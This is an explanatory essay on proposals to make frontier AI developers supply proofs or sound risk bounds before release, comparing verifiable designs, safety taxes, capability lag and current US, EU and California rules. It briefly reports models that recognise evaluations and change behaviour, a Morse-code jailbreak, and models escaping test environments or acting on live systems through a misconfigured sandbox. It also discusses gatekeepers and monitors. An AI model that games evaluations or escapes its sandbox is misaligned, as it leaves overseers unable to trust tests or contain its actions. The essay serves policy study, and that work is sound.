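# Requiring safety guarantees from frontier AI developers when verifiable designs are less capable

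## The question and the ideas it rests on

A guarantee requirement is a proposed legal rule for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. It would bar them from training, using or releasing a system without a guarantee, which is either a proof that the system is safe or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does harm, under stated assumptions about the world. Present AI laws require much less. A practical difficulty is that the systems anyone can produce a guarantee for are less capable than the ones companies sell.

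Suppose a regulator tells a company that it can sell its next chatbot only if it proves that the chatbot will never help a user make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody knows how to write that proof for a large language model. The company could comply by selling a narrower product, such as a program that designs proteins and passes every design through a checked filter. But customers would still want the chatbot, and a firm in another country might supply it. Some researchers think the regulator should require the proof anyway, while others think the requirement would only change who builds the dangerous system.

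*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for guarantees. Its seventeen authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that above some threshold of risk or capability the developer should have to show that a system is safe, much as the makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must meet strict certification rules. They drew a comparison with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also thought that AI systems with guarantees could stay competitive with those without.

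That last hope concerns the future. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that, with current models and methods, such techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has since changed the course of one of the programmes built on the idea. In 2024 the programme set out to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers, which are checked components that pass on an untrusted system's output only if it meets a specification. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely and that frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme expected. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools.

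### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that obtain guarantees from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A very small example can show what each part does.

Suppose an electric heater warms a tank of water that must never get hotter than 80 °C. Once a minute, a learned program whose inner workings nobody understands decides whether the heater should be on.

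The world model is a mathematical description of how the program's outputs affect its surroundings. In the tank's world model, the water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute when the heater is on and does not warm when the heater is off. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. For the tank, it is that T ≤ 80 at all times, where T is the temperature. The verifier is the procedure that checks the system, or its outputs, against the specification and issues a certificate that others can check.

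The system fails the check because nothing stops the program from switching the heater on at 79 degrees. So an engineer places a gatekeeper between the program and the heater. It forwards the "on" command only when the water is at 78 degrees or below, and otherwise keeps the heater off. There is now a short proof that the system passes. Suppose that T ≤ 80 at some minute.

- If T ≤ 78, the worst the program can do is heat, and a minute later the temperature is at most 78 + 2 = 80.
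- If T lies between 78 and 80, the heater stays off, and a minute later the temperature is no higher than before.

Either way, the limit still holds a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that. So a tank that starts at or below 80 degrees stays there, whatever the program does.

The proof doesn't depend on knowing how the program works inside, which is much of its appeal for AI. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann described the three parts as a gate that an AI system's proposed action must pass before it can affect the world. The system behind the gate can be as opaque as today's language models. Alternatively, developers can build the system itself so that a proof about it is possible. Either approach results in what can be called a verifiable design, meaning a system built so that someone can produce a guarantee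 about it or its outputs.

Checking a proof can take far less work than finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker needs a few hundred lines of human-written code. A regulator who trusts that code does not have to trust the developer or the AI system that found the proof. The regulator does have to accept the world model and the specification, because the guarantee is only as good as they are. For example, a proof that water will stay below boiling point may rely on a world model that assumes a heater of a certain power. If someone installs a stronger heater, the proof is still valid for the model, but the real water can boil.

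Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this dependence in a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million per minute for the tank. Over a day, which has 1,440 minutes, the chance that the system is unsafe is at most about 0.14%. Over a year, the same proof allows a chance of about 41%, which is hardly a guarantee.

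The hard parts of guaranteeing a frontier AI system's safety are writing the specification and modeling the world the system acts in. A specification for a machine that makes DNA to order could prohibit making the DNA of certain known pathogens. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm and a model of what people do with advice, and researchers disagree about how much of this could ever be described mathematically.

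### Proof and testing

Frontier developers now rely mainly on tests to assess safety. Evaluators give a model questions and tasks, and red teams try to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a failure, the developer can correct it or hold the model back, but it is less clear what they have learned if they find none. In *The Humble Programmer*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1972) wrote that testing is a good way to show that a program has bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

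The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a program has only finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them amounts to a proof. This is feasible for the gatekeeper on the water tank. If its thermometer reads from 0 to 100 degrees in tenths, the 1,001 possible readings and two possible commands make 2,002 cases, which a computer can check immediately. A language model has too many possible inputs to test this way. If it reads text in units from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs that are only twenty units long.

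So testers check only a sample of a system's behaviour, and users then find failures that the sample missed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system was public.

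Tests can also yield a numerical estimate of how often a system fails. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues would conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. (Under the usual statistical rule, that result excludes only rates above about three failures per million miles, at 95% confidence.) Both estimates hold only if future roads resemble those in the test. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the estimates no longer apply.

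Tests of an AI model may not represent its behaviour in real use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A proof does not depend on a sample in this way. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said of AI-written code that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to game than a set of test cases, since the proof must hold for all cases.

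Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of checking safety from 0 to 10, with many falling between spot checks and proofs. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, and automated searches for failures are at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the evaluator can calculate how much of the space of possibilities remains unexamined. Level 9 is a sound bound, meaning one that the true probability of failure never exceeds. A proof that the probability is zero relative to the world model is one such bound. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes estimates that approach a correct bound only as computing power grows without limit. A regulator could do little with those estimates, because no developer has unlimited computing power.

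Critics can fairly reply that a proof replaces doubt about untested inputs with doubt about the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but they answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them.

### The safety tax and the capability lag

Without the gatekeeper, a good program might hold the water in the tank at 79.5 degrees all day, but with it the program has to let the water cool to 78 before heating it again. This loss is an example of a safety tax, which is the extra money, time or lost capability that results from using a safety measure. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, describes the two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by making a system safe and has no reason to do otherwise. With the maximum tax, the safe system has lost all its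 performance.

Real safety measures fall somewhere between these extremes, and their drawbacks differ. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, development expense and delayed release. It also suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing that the safer model needs at run time to match the other model's results. If the safer model can match them only by producing two answers each time and keeping the better one, the tax is 100%.

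A safety tax may change as systems improve. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets it vary with the level of capability, so a single curve can describe both a problem that researchers solve once and a permanent cost to developers. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for something close to a problem solved once. Developers have to repeat tests for each new model, whereas a good specification and a scalable verification method would serve many models, at a much lower cost for each. Dijkstra expected no tax at all. He advised programmers to let program and proof "grow hand in hand" and to write only programs simple enough for this, which would save them the time they spent finding bugs. He thought this could cut the labour of programming to a few percent of its previous level by the end of the 1970s, but most commercial software is still released without a proof.

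The capability lag is the time between the unconstrained frontier reaching a capability and a verifiable design reaching it. If the best unverified model first passes an exam in January, and a verifiable design first passes it in July of the following year, the lag on that exam is eighteen months. The lag can differ greatly from task to task. There may be none for running a water heater, while for open-ended conversation nobody can yet say when it would end. A low tax does not imply a short lag, since a design may be cheap to run and still arrive years late.

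The idea is close to date-competitiveness, which Kokotajlo (2020) distinguished from performance and cost competitiveness in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. In his example, a project's system is twice as capable as its rival's at half the price but takes 100 days longer to build. The project loses if the first system to arrive gives its owner decisive power, but the delay hardly matters if AI transforms the economy gradually over several decades.

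### Why competitiveness is a crux

*Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, defines a crux for a belief as a second belief where changing your mind about the second would also change your mind a lot about the first. Competitiveness is a crux for anyone who opposes a guarantee requirement because verifiable designs are less capable, and who would support one if those designs caught up. It is also a crux for supporters who assume the designs will catch up soon and would drop their support if they learned otherwise.

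New measurements of the lag should make no difference to some people in the dispute, though. A person who believes that unverified frontier systems may well kill everyone will accept a very long lag. Someone who thinks the proofs would leave out the harms that matter has no use for them, even if they cause no lag.

For those whom it does move, the reasoning extends a familiar commercial argument. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* gives the standard form, in which a lab that accepts a large safety tax gets undercut by one that does not. The essay also raises doubts about whether the tax must fall equally on everything a system does. Applied to a requirement for safety guarantees, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

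1. Verifiable designs lag. At any given time, the systems for which a developer can produce a guarantee are less capable or more expensive than the best systems without one.
2. Developers under the rule fall behind. They have a weaker or dearer product to offer, and they lose customers and investment to developers whom the rule does not bind.
3. Other developers then build the unverified systems elsewhere, in places or forms that the rule does not reach.
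4. So the rule adds cost without adding safety.

Very little of this argument is specific to guarantees. If we replaced "verifiable" with "safer", the argument would count against almost any burdensome safety rule for a product that people can make in more than one country, and many such rules exist. Its strength must therefore come from facts specific to AI.

Each premise could be false, and later sections examine each one. The first may be true of general chatbots but not of systems that control a power grid. The second assumes that rivals escape the rule, and *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* makes an exception for markets where someone enforces the same standard on every company. It might also be false if customers pay extra for a certificate. The third depends on whether the engineers, chips and buyers that frontier development needs can move beyond the rule's reach. Supporters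 also respond to the third premise by arguing that rivals can check a certificate without trusting each other, which could make it easier for governments to agree on a common rule. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the systems built elsewhere do as much harm as the rule prevents at home and the rule does not speed up the development of verifiable designs.

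## What a guarantee requirement would demand, and what the law asks now

A guarantee requirement would be the strictest of several duties a legislature could place on frontier developers. The duties differ in the evidence they call for, but they differ more in who has to supply that evidence and what happens to a model when the evidence is missing or unclear.

Suppose a company has trained a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Outside experts spend a month trying to get dangerous instructions out of it. They fail, but warn the regulator that they can't rule out the danger. Whether the company may release the model depends on what the law requires.

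| Duty | Who must show what | May the company release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The developer describes how it handles risk and follows its own description | Yes, if its own framework allows it |
| Submit to independent testing | The developer gives outsiders access, and they or the government must find a danger | Yes, because nobody found one |
| Present a safety case | The developer must persuade a regulator that the model is safe enough for a stated use | Only if the regulator accepts the argument |
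| Show a sound numerical bound | The developer must show that the probability of harm is below a legal limit | No, because a failed search for a danger is not a bound |
| Supply a machine-checkable proof | The developer must hand over a proof that a program can check | No, because there is no proof to check |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot release the model while its safety is in doubt, whereas under a testing requirement the developer gets the benefit of the doubt. Similarly, a new medicine cannot be sold until a regulator accepts the trials, but a new chair can be sold until someone shows that it is dangerous. A testing law can also shift the burden to the developer if it makes a passing result a condition of release, although the evidence is still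 only a sample of the model's behaviour.

A numerical limit also requires more of lawmakers, who have to choose which harm to limit, over what period and at what level. Aviation regulators have done this for large airliners, where engineers must show that a catastrophic failure is likely no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "societal risk curve", which sets a maximum yearly frequency for harms of each size. Such a curve might allow an accident that kills ten people to happen once a century, and one that kills ten thousand to happen once in a million years.

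Writing such a limit is much easier than showing that a frontier model meets it. As with the autonomous car's test miles, a developer that wants 95% confidence that fewer than one request in a million leads to serious harm needs about three million representative requests without a failure. Engineers in other industries achieve very low failure rates by combining components. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, so if their failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² uses. Under the same assumption, two filters that each miss one dangerous request in a thousand would together miss one in a million. But a cleverly disguised request may well fool both filters, so the combined rate could be close to one in a thousand. The regulator would need evidence that the filters fail independently, which is harder to get than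 each filter's failure rate.

Even with a machine-checkable proof, officials would have to accept the world model and the safety specification before the proof could count for anything.

### Prescribing a design or a result

A law about the water tank in the previous section could prescribe a design by requiring every owner to fit a gatekeeper that cuts off the heater at 78 degrees. Or it could prescribe only a result by requiring that the water never go above 80 degrees. The owner could then fit the gatekeeper, buy a weaker heater or use a method the lawmakers never thought of.

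An AI safety rule can prescribe a design, such as requiring every chatbot answer to pass through a checked filter, or a result, such as requiring that the chatbot have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. Inspectors can enforce the design rule fairly easily because they only have to see whether the filter is there, but the filter may be the wrong one or may become obsolete within a year. The result rule leaves engineers free to improve their methods, but regulators can't enforce it by counting attacks. They have to judge the probability in advance, and therefore have to say what evidence they will accept.

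A guarantee requirement prescribes both a result and the form of the evidence for it. Any design formally qualifies if its developer can produce a proof or a sound bound, but if only some designs can yield that evidence, the law in effect bans the rest. If large language models cannot yield it, a company that sells nothing else would gain little from being free to choose its design. The capability lag matters so much to the dispute because the requirement could then limit people to less capable systems.

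### What supporters ask of the law

Dalrymple and colleagues leave open the threshold of risk or capability above which developers would bear the burden of proof, but they suggest where testing stops being enough. They use the AI company Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, a scale of increasing danger. At level 3, a system substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on its own to a limited degree. In 2024 they placed many language models at level 2, and they expected evidence based on an explicit world model to become increasingly critical from level 3 onwards.

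Their demand is more flexible than the word "guarantee" may suggest. They want a positive safety case with quantifiable guarantees, which the developer can build from experiments, theory or both. Ideally, they would have the public decide through collective deliberation how much risk is acceptable, and have that decision written into the specification. They are therefore asking for a numerical bound, and they treat proof as the best available way to reach it.

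Two of the seventeen authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had taken a stricter position the year before. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that building AI systems that provably satisfy human requirements is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. If they are right, a legislature should not settle for a safety case or a statistical estimate once systems reach that level.

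The claim depends on how much remaining risk is compatible with control. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster does not need a proof if another method can establish that the risk is no higher. The claim is also about systems that might escape human control, so it gives little reason to demand proofs for a chatbot whose worst fault is bad tax advice.

In 2024, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that Tegmark co-founded, asked Congress for a less demanding requirement. The most advanced general-purpose systems would need licences, developers would have to prove that a system is suitable for release, and independent auditors could prohibit a release. Developers would therefore have to make a safety case, which they could in principle do without a mathematical proof or a numerical estimate of risk.

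### State and European rules

The American laws now in force are near the weak end of the scale. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislative Analyst's Office says it mainly requires public reporting of capabilities, intended uses, risks and safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework every year explaining how they identify, assess and reduce major risks. They must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks that arise from using their own models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets civil penalties for violations. A developer violates SB 53 if it fails to publish its framework or doesn't follow it, but the state doesn't have to agree that the framework is adequate.

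New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a safety case. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report justifying that judgement. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, its risk estimates may be qualitative, and it can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

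California has begun to build up independent testing. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. When SB 813 was still a bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two levels of standard: a minimum level for whether a system met California's legal requirements, and an advanced level for whether it substantially exceeded them. Only the verification organisations, which the committee's analysts called "effectively super-auditors", would assess the advanced level.

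On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations that would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

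These are recommendations that the legislature would have to turn into law. Their strictness would depend on how the final text defined "verification". If verifiers had to certify that a model met a stated limit on risk, the law would come close to requiring a guarantee. If they only had to confirm that the developer had run the agreed tests, the law would make independent testing compulsory without requiring a guarantee.

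### Federal control over releases

News reports in 2026 disagreed about whether the US federal government was already deciding which models companies could release, partly because what officials did differed from the formal rules.

The system is formally voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order expressly says it should not be read as authorizing mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The government would use a classified process to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered.

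Yet the same month, the government stopped a release. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of a model with strong hacking abilities. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test the model beforehand and approved it. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could have access to Fable or the related Mythos model. It could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, as Cody recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

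Lawfare reports that the administration and Anthropic explain the letter very differently. The administration says someone had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic says a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

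Neither account mentions a standard of evidence that Anthropic could have met in advance. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. No proof about the model could have satisfied that condition, because it concerned the government's defences. In the end, officials lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

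OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, faced a softer form of control. O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that OpenAI limited the model to customers the administration had approved, at the administration's request. OpenAI called the step temporary and said such a process should not become the long-term default. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was deciding which companies and other organizations could use the latest models, according to two people familiar with the matter. A White House official responded that the administration does not approve releases by private companies.

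Both statements could be accurate. The government has no general power to license models, but it can make a request, and after June every developer knew what might follow a refusal. It is uncertain whether a court would uphold another such letter. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter targeted the models themselves, and possibly foreigners' potential access to controlled information through them. The export-control bureau had previously said that potential access does not count as a release of information. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Lutnick that called the action a significant new use of export powers and questioned what it would mean for other developers. The head of the bureau told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

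The voluntary system has not become much more open since. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November, the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office. PBS News reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) that this had raised concerns about the centre's independence.

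This arrangement can restrict a developer as much as a licence would, while offering less certainty. A guarantee requirement would at least state in advance what the developer has to show. Under the present arrangement, a company could work for years on a verifiable design with no assurance that its certificate would count for anything.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several replacements for this arrangement. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. LegiScan lists it as pending in committee. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on bigger companies.

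A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the company's measures were adequate and report at least every six months. The company would then have fourteen days to describe how it planned to fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on the plan.

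A very large developer that failed to hire a verifier, or denied it access, could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not make the verifier's approval a condition of release. If the verifier reported that it could not tell whether a model was safe, the company could keep selling the model unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an emergency order. If the company contested a provisional order, the Secretary, not the company, would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supported it. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

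The bill would also limit the kind of action the government took in June. Any federal official, including the President, would have to use the emergency procedure to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control letter on that ground would be unenforceable.

An earlier House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, has a similar structure. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish frameworks, issue a safety report before each new frontier model, and undergo audits by licensed verifiers. Roll Call adds that the draft would override, for three years, state laws on model development.

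Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. In September the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. The strength of a blocking power depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. An opaque model with no known faults could be released if officials had to show that it was dangerous, but not if the company had to show that it was safe.

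Some proposals would require checks before release. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have put the Department of Energy in charge of approvals, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. On December 4, 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal that would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy certain systems and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. No federal law now requires a risk evaluation before release, according to the institute's summary. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and pause advanced AI development until a new agency had a process for reviewing models, according to the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

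According to their texts or published descriptions, none of these measures sets a numerical limit on risk or calls for a proof. The FRONTIER Act comes nearest to a quantitative test, because it directs verifiers to consider the probability and magnitude of both benefits and catastrophic risks. Under the Act, a developer's safety measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test doesn't require a guarantee of safety, and it can favour a system with weaker evidence of safety over one with stronger evidence.

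For example, suppose a general chatbot brings $20 billion a year in benefits and has a 5% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $2 billion. Its expected damage is $100 million a year, so it easily passes the benefit test if the verifier only compares average benefits with average damage. A less capable verifiable design might bring $5 billion a year in benefits, with a one-in-a-million chance each year of the same disaster. It also passes, but customers will probably buy the chatbot. A legal limit of one in a million per year would allow only the verifiable design, because the chatbot's risk is 50,000 times the limit. Of the two rules, only the benefit test lets greater capability make up for greater danger.

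## What the guarantees would and would not cover

The one-in-a-million risk figure in that example would help a regulator only if it held in the real world as well as in a mathematical model. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that developers can establish such a figure for the dangers people fear most. If the critics are right, requiring guarantees would be a bad rule even if verifiable designs were cheap and highly capable.

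### Proofs about models

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof covers a system of symbols, not the physical world. His example is the spacecraft that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the code would not make its onboard software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even a perfect proof would have left about four-fifths of the risk in place.

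The same gap exists in more ordinary settings. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) considers AI agents that spend money on someone's behalf. A proof can establish that every recorded payment stays within the budget, but not that the seller charged no extra fees.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. In three of 141,006 reviewed runs, a misconfigured test environment gave them access anyway, and they got into the live systems of three organisations, treating them as part of the exercise. Anyone who had proved the exercise harmless would have used a world model with no internet connection, and the proof would have been valid despite that false assumption.

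Nora Ammann answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that no model matches the world exactly, but argues that a vague model can still support a guarantee if it is a sound overapproximation. This means that the outcomes the model allows include everything that could really happen after any action, in any situation that can arise. If none of the outcomes the model allows after an action is harmful, then none of the outcomes that could really happen is harmful either.

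The water tank shows how a more cautious world model can make a system less useful. Its model assumes that the water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute. If the real heater adds between 1.2 and 1.6 degrees, depending on the voltage, the model is imprecise but sound, and the gatekeeper can allow heating up to 78 degrees. If an engineer assumed a maximum of 5 degrees a minute, the gatekeeper would have to cut off the heater at 75. With an assumed maximum of 80 degrees a minute, the proof would still be valid, but the water would stay cold.

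The practical question is whether a model can be cautious enough to be sound and still precise enough to be useful. There also has to be evidence that it is sound. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* argues that formal methods can narrow the gap between model and world but cannot certify that it has closed, because any formal description of the world is another model. The evidence has to come from measurement and science. It is easy to get for the tank, since the heater's rated power and the volume of water limit how fast the temperature can rise.

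Ammann would add a monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows. If the water warmed by 3 degrees in a minute, the monitor would hand control to a simple backup that keeps the heater off. In one design she describes, engineers only have to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system back to safety. They don't have to prove that the main controller is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a backup, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, are dangerous to switch off.

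Every guarantee rests on assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them while the system runs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, approves of monitoring, but he went too far when he argued in a comment on Ammann's essay that anyone who believed in the guarantee would see no point in it. Monitoring's weakness is that it needs time to work. With the tank, there is a warning before the water boils, but once a company has shipped a dangerous piece of DNA to a customer, noticing the mistake may not help much.

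Dickson also expects guarantees about physical systems to hold only for short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees could still be useful if the system had to stop, or switch to its backup, unless someone had verified it for the next period. Renewing the tank's guarantee daily would help only if an engineer also measured the heater again, because repeating yesterday's proof with yesterday's model would not reveal that someone had installed a stronger heater.

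### Screening DNA

A sound and useful model is much harder to find in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that approves a DNA sequence for manufacture only after verifying that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over years. He notes that in 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for twenty minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

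Ammann agrees that this kind of precision is out of reach, but says a guarantee doesn't need it. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect anyone. A screening program could therefore pair each protein that the virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If the virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 relevant surface proteins, the program would have 90,000 small problems to solve instead of a single problem too large to solve. If no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect people, regardless of what it could do inside a cell.

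The screen ignores everything that happens after a sequence enters a human cell, so it has to treat every sequence that could enter as dangerous. Doctors use modified viruses to carry working genes into patients' cells, and Ammann acknowledges that her screen would reject some helpful gene therapies. Suppose a DNA company receives 10,000 orders, of which 100 are for sequences that could enter human cells, and two of those are dangerous. The screen would stop both dangerous orders and 98 harmless ones, some of them possibly for medicines. The company could approve some of those 98 by proving, for instance, that a particular virus cannot copy itself inside a cell, but that would require a sound model of the inside of the cell, and the biology would get harder to model with each exception.

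Ammann would reduce the loss in another way, by stockpiling antibodies against the proteins that help viruses enter cells. The company would then refuse only the sequences for which no antibody exists. She says this is too hard for current technology in various ways.

Even a perfect version of the screen would cover only viruses that infect humans. It would miss a lethal toxin, or a wheat virus that could cause a famine. Dickson points out that someone could also use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to put a harmful sequence directly into a person's cells. The 90,000 calculations would also have to err on the safe side, which biologists probably can't promise yet. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

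Steve Omohundro replied in another comment on Ammann's essay that he and Max Tegmark had in mind a list of permitted DNA sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board, and a proof that the synthesis machine cannot make anything else. He said they had never proposed that a machine should work out which DNA is safe. Proving that the machine keeps to the list is far easier, because the program only has to compare each order with the list. But the machine could not make a new sequence until the board had approved it, and the proof would not cover the board's judgement about which sequences are safe. A list of forbidden pathogens would hardly restrict research, but it would let through any pathogen missing from the list.

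### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds objects to the framework more generally because a developer who presents a proof still has to convince everyone that the world model is accurate enough and that the verification is sound. In his view, this moves the problem without solving it. He would rather engineers spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why each possibility would or would not be a problem. He also considers the inner workings of AI models impossible to verify. Even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the tools, and a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the program that runs.

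His opponents mostly agree with him on that last point. Omohundro thinks direct verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. He and Ammann would rely on gatekeepers instead, and the untrusted system would have to supply a proof with each proposal.

Ammann agrees with Dalrymple and colleagues that the world model at least makes a method's assumptions explicit. Omohundro compares building such a model to ordinary engineering. Chip designers can't predict the behaviour of every atom, but they follow design rules that make a chip's behaviour predictable. Security engineers start by describing the attacker. If the attacker can reach a machine only through its digital connections, a proof about the software is enough, but if the attacker can open the case, the engineers also need a model of the physical device.

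Describing the attacker is a form of threat modelling, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a company worries that its AI agent will email customer records to outsiders. A threat modeller would write the danger down and argue that a filter on outgoing mail deals with it. A proof could then show that every outgoing message passes through the filter. The proof would be of little use if nobody had identified the danger, and threat modelling can't help with a danger that everyone overlooked either. Hatfield-Dodds's argument therefore gives a regulator a good reason to ask for a threat model in every case, but a much weaker reason to do without proofs where developers can supply them.

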